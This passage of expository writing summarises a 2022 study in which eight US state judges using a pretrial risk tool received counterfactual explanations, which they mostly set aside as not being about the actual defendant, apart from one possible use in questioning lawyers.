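Someone who contests a decision must also convince the person reviewing it. Yacoby, Green and colleagues, in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), gave counterfactual explanations to eight sitting US state judges. The judges already used the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. They decided invented defendants' cases, saw which single changes to each record would have altered the tool's recommendation, and could then revise their decisions.

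At first the judges took the hypothetical changes for facts. One asked what a pending charge was for, though the defendant had none. Once they understood, they generally ignored the explanations, saying they had to judge the actual defendant. The last four judges received more training but reacted the same way. Eight is a small sample, and these judges were making first decisions, not hearing challenges to a model. But their reaction was consistent, and a loan officer might respond similarly to an applicant who complains that a slightly larger loan would have been approved.

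One judge said they might use the explanations to decide what to ask the lawyers. If a recommendation depended on a court date missed more than two years ago, the judge might ask whether the defendant's life had changed since then. The answer would be a fact about the defendant, and the judges were willing to consider such facts.
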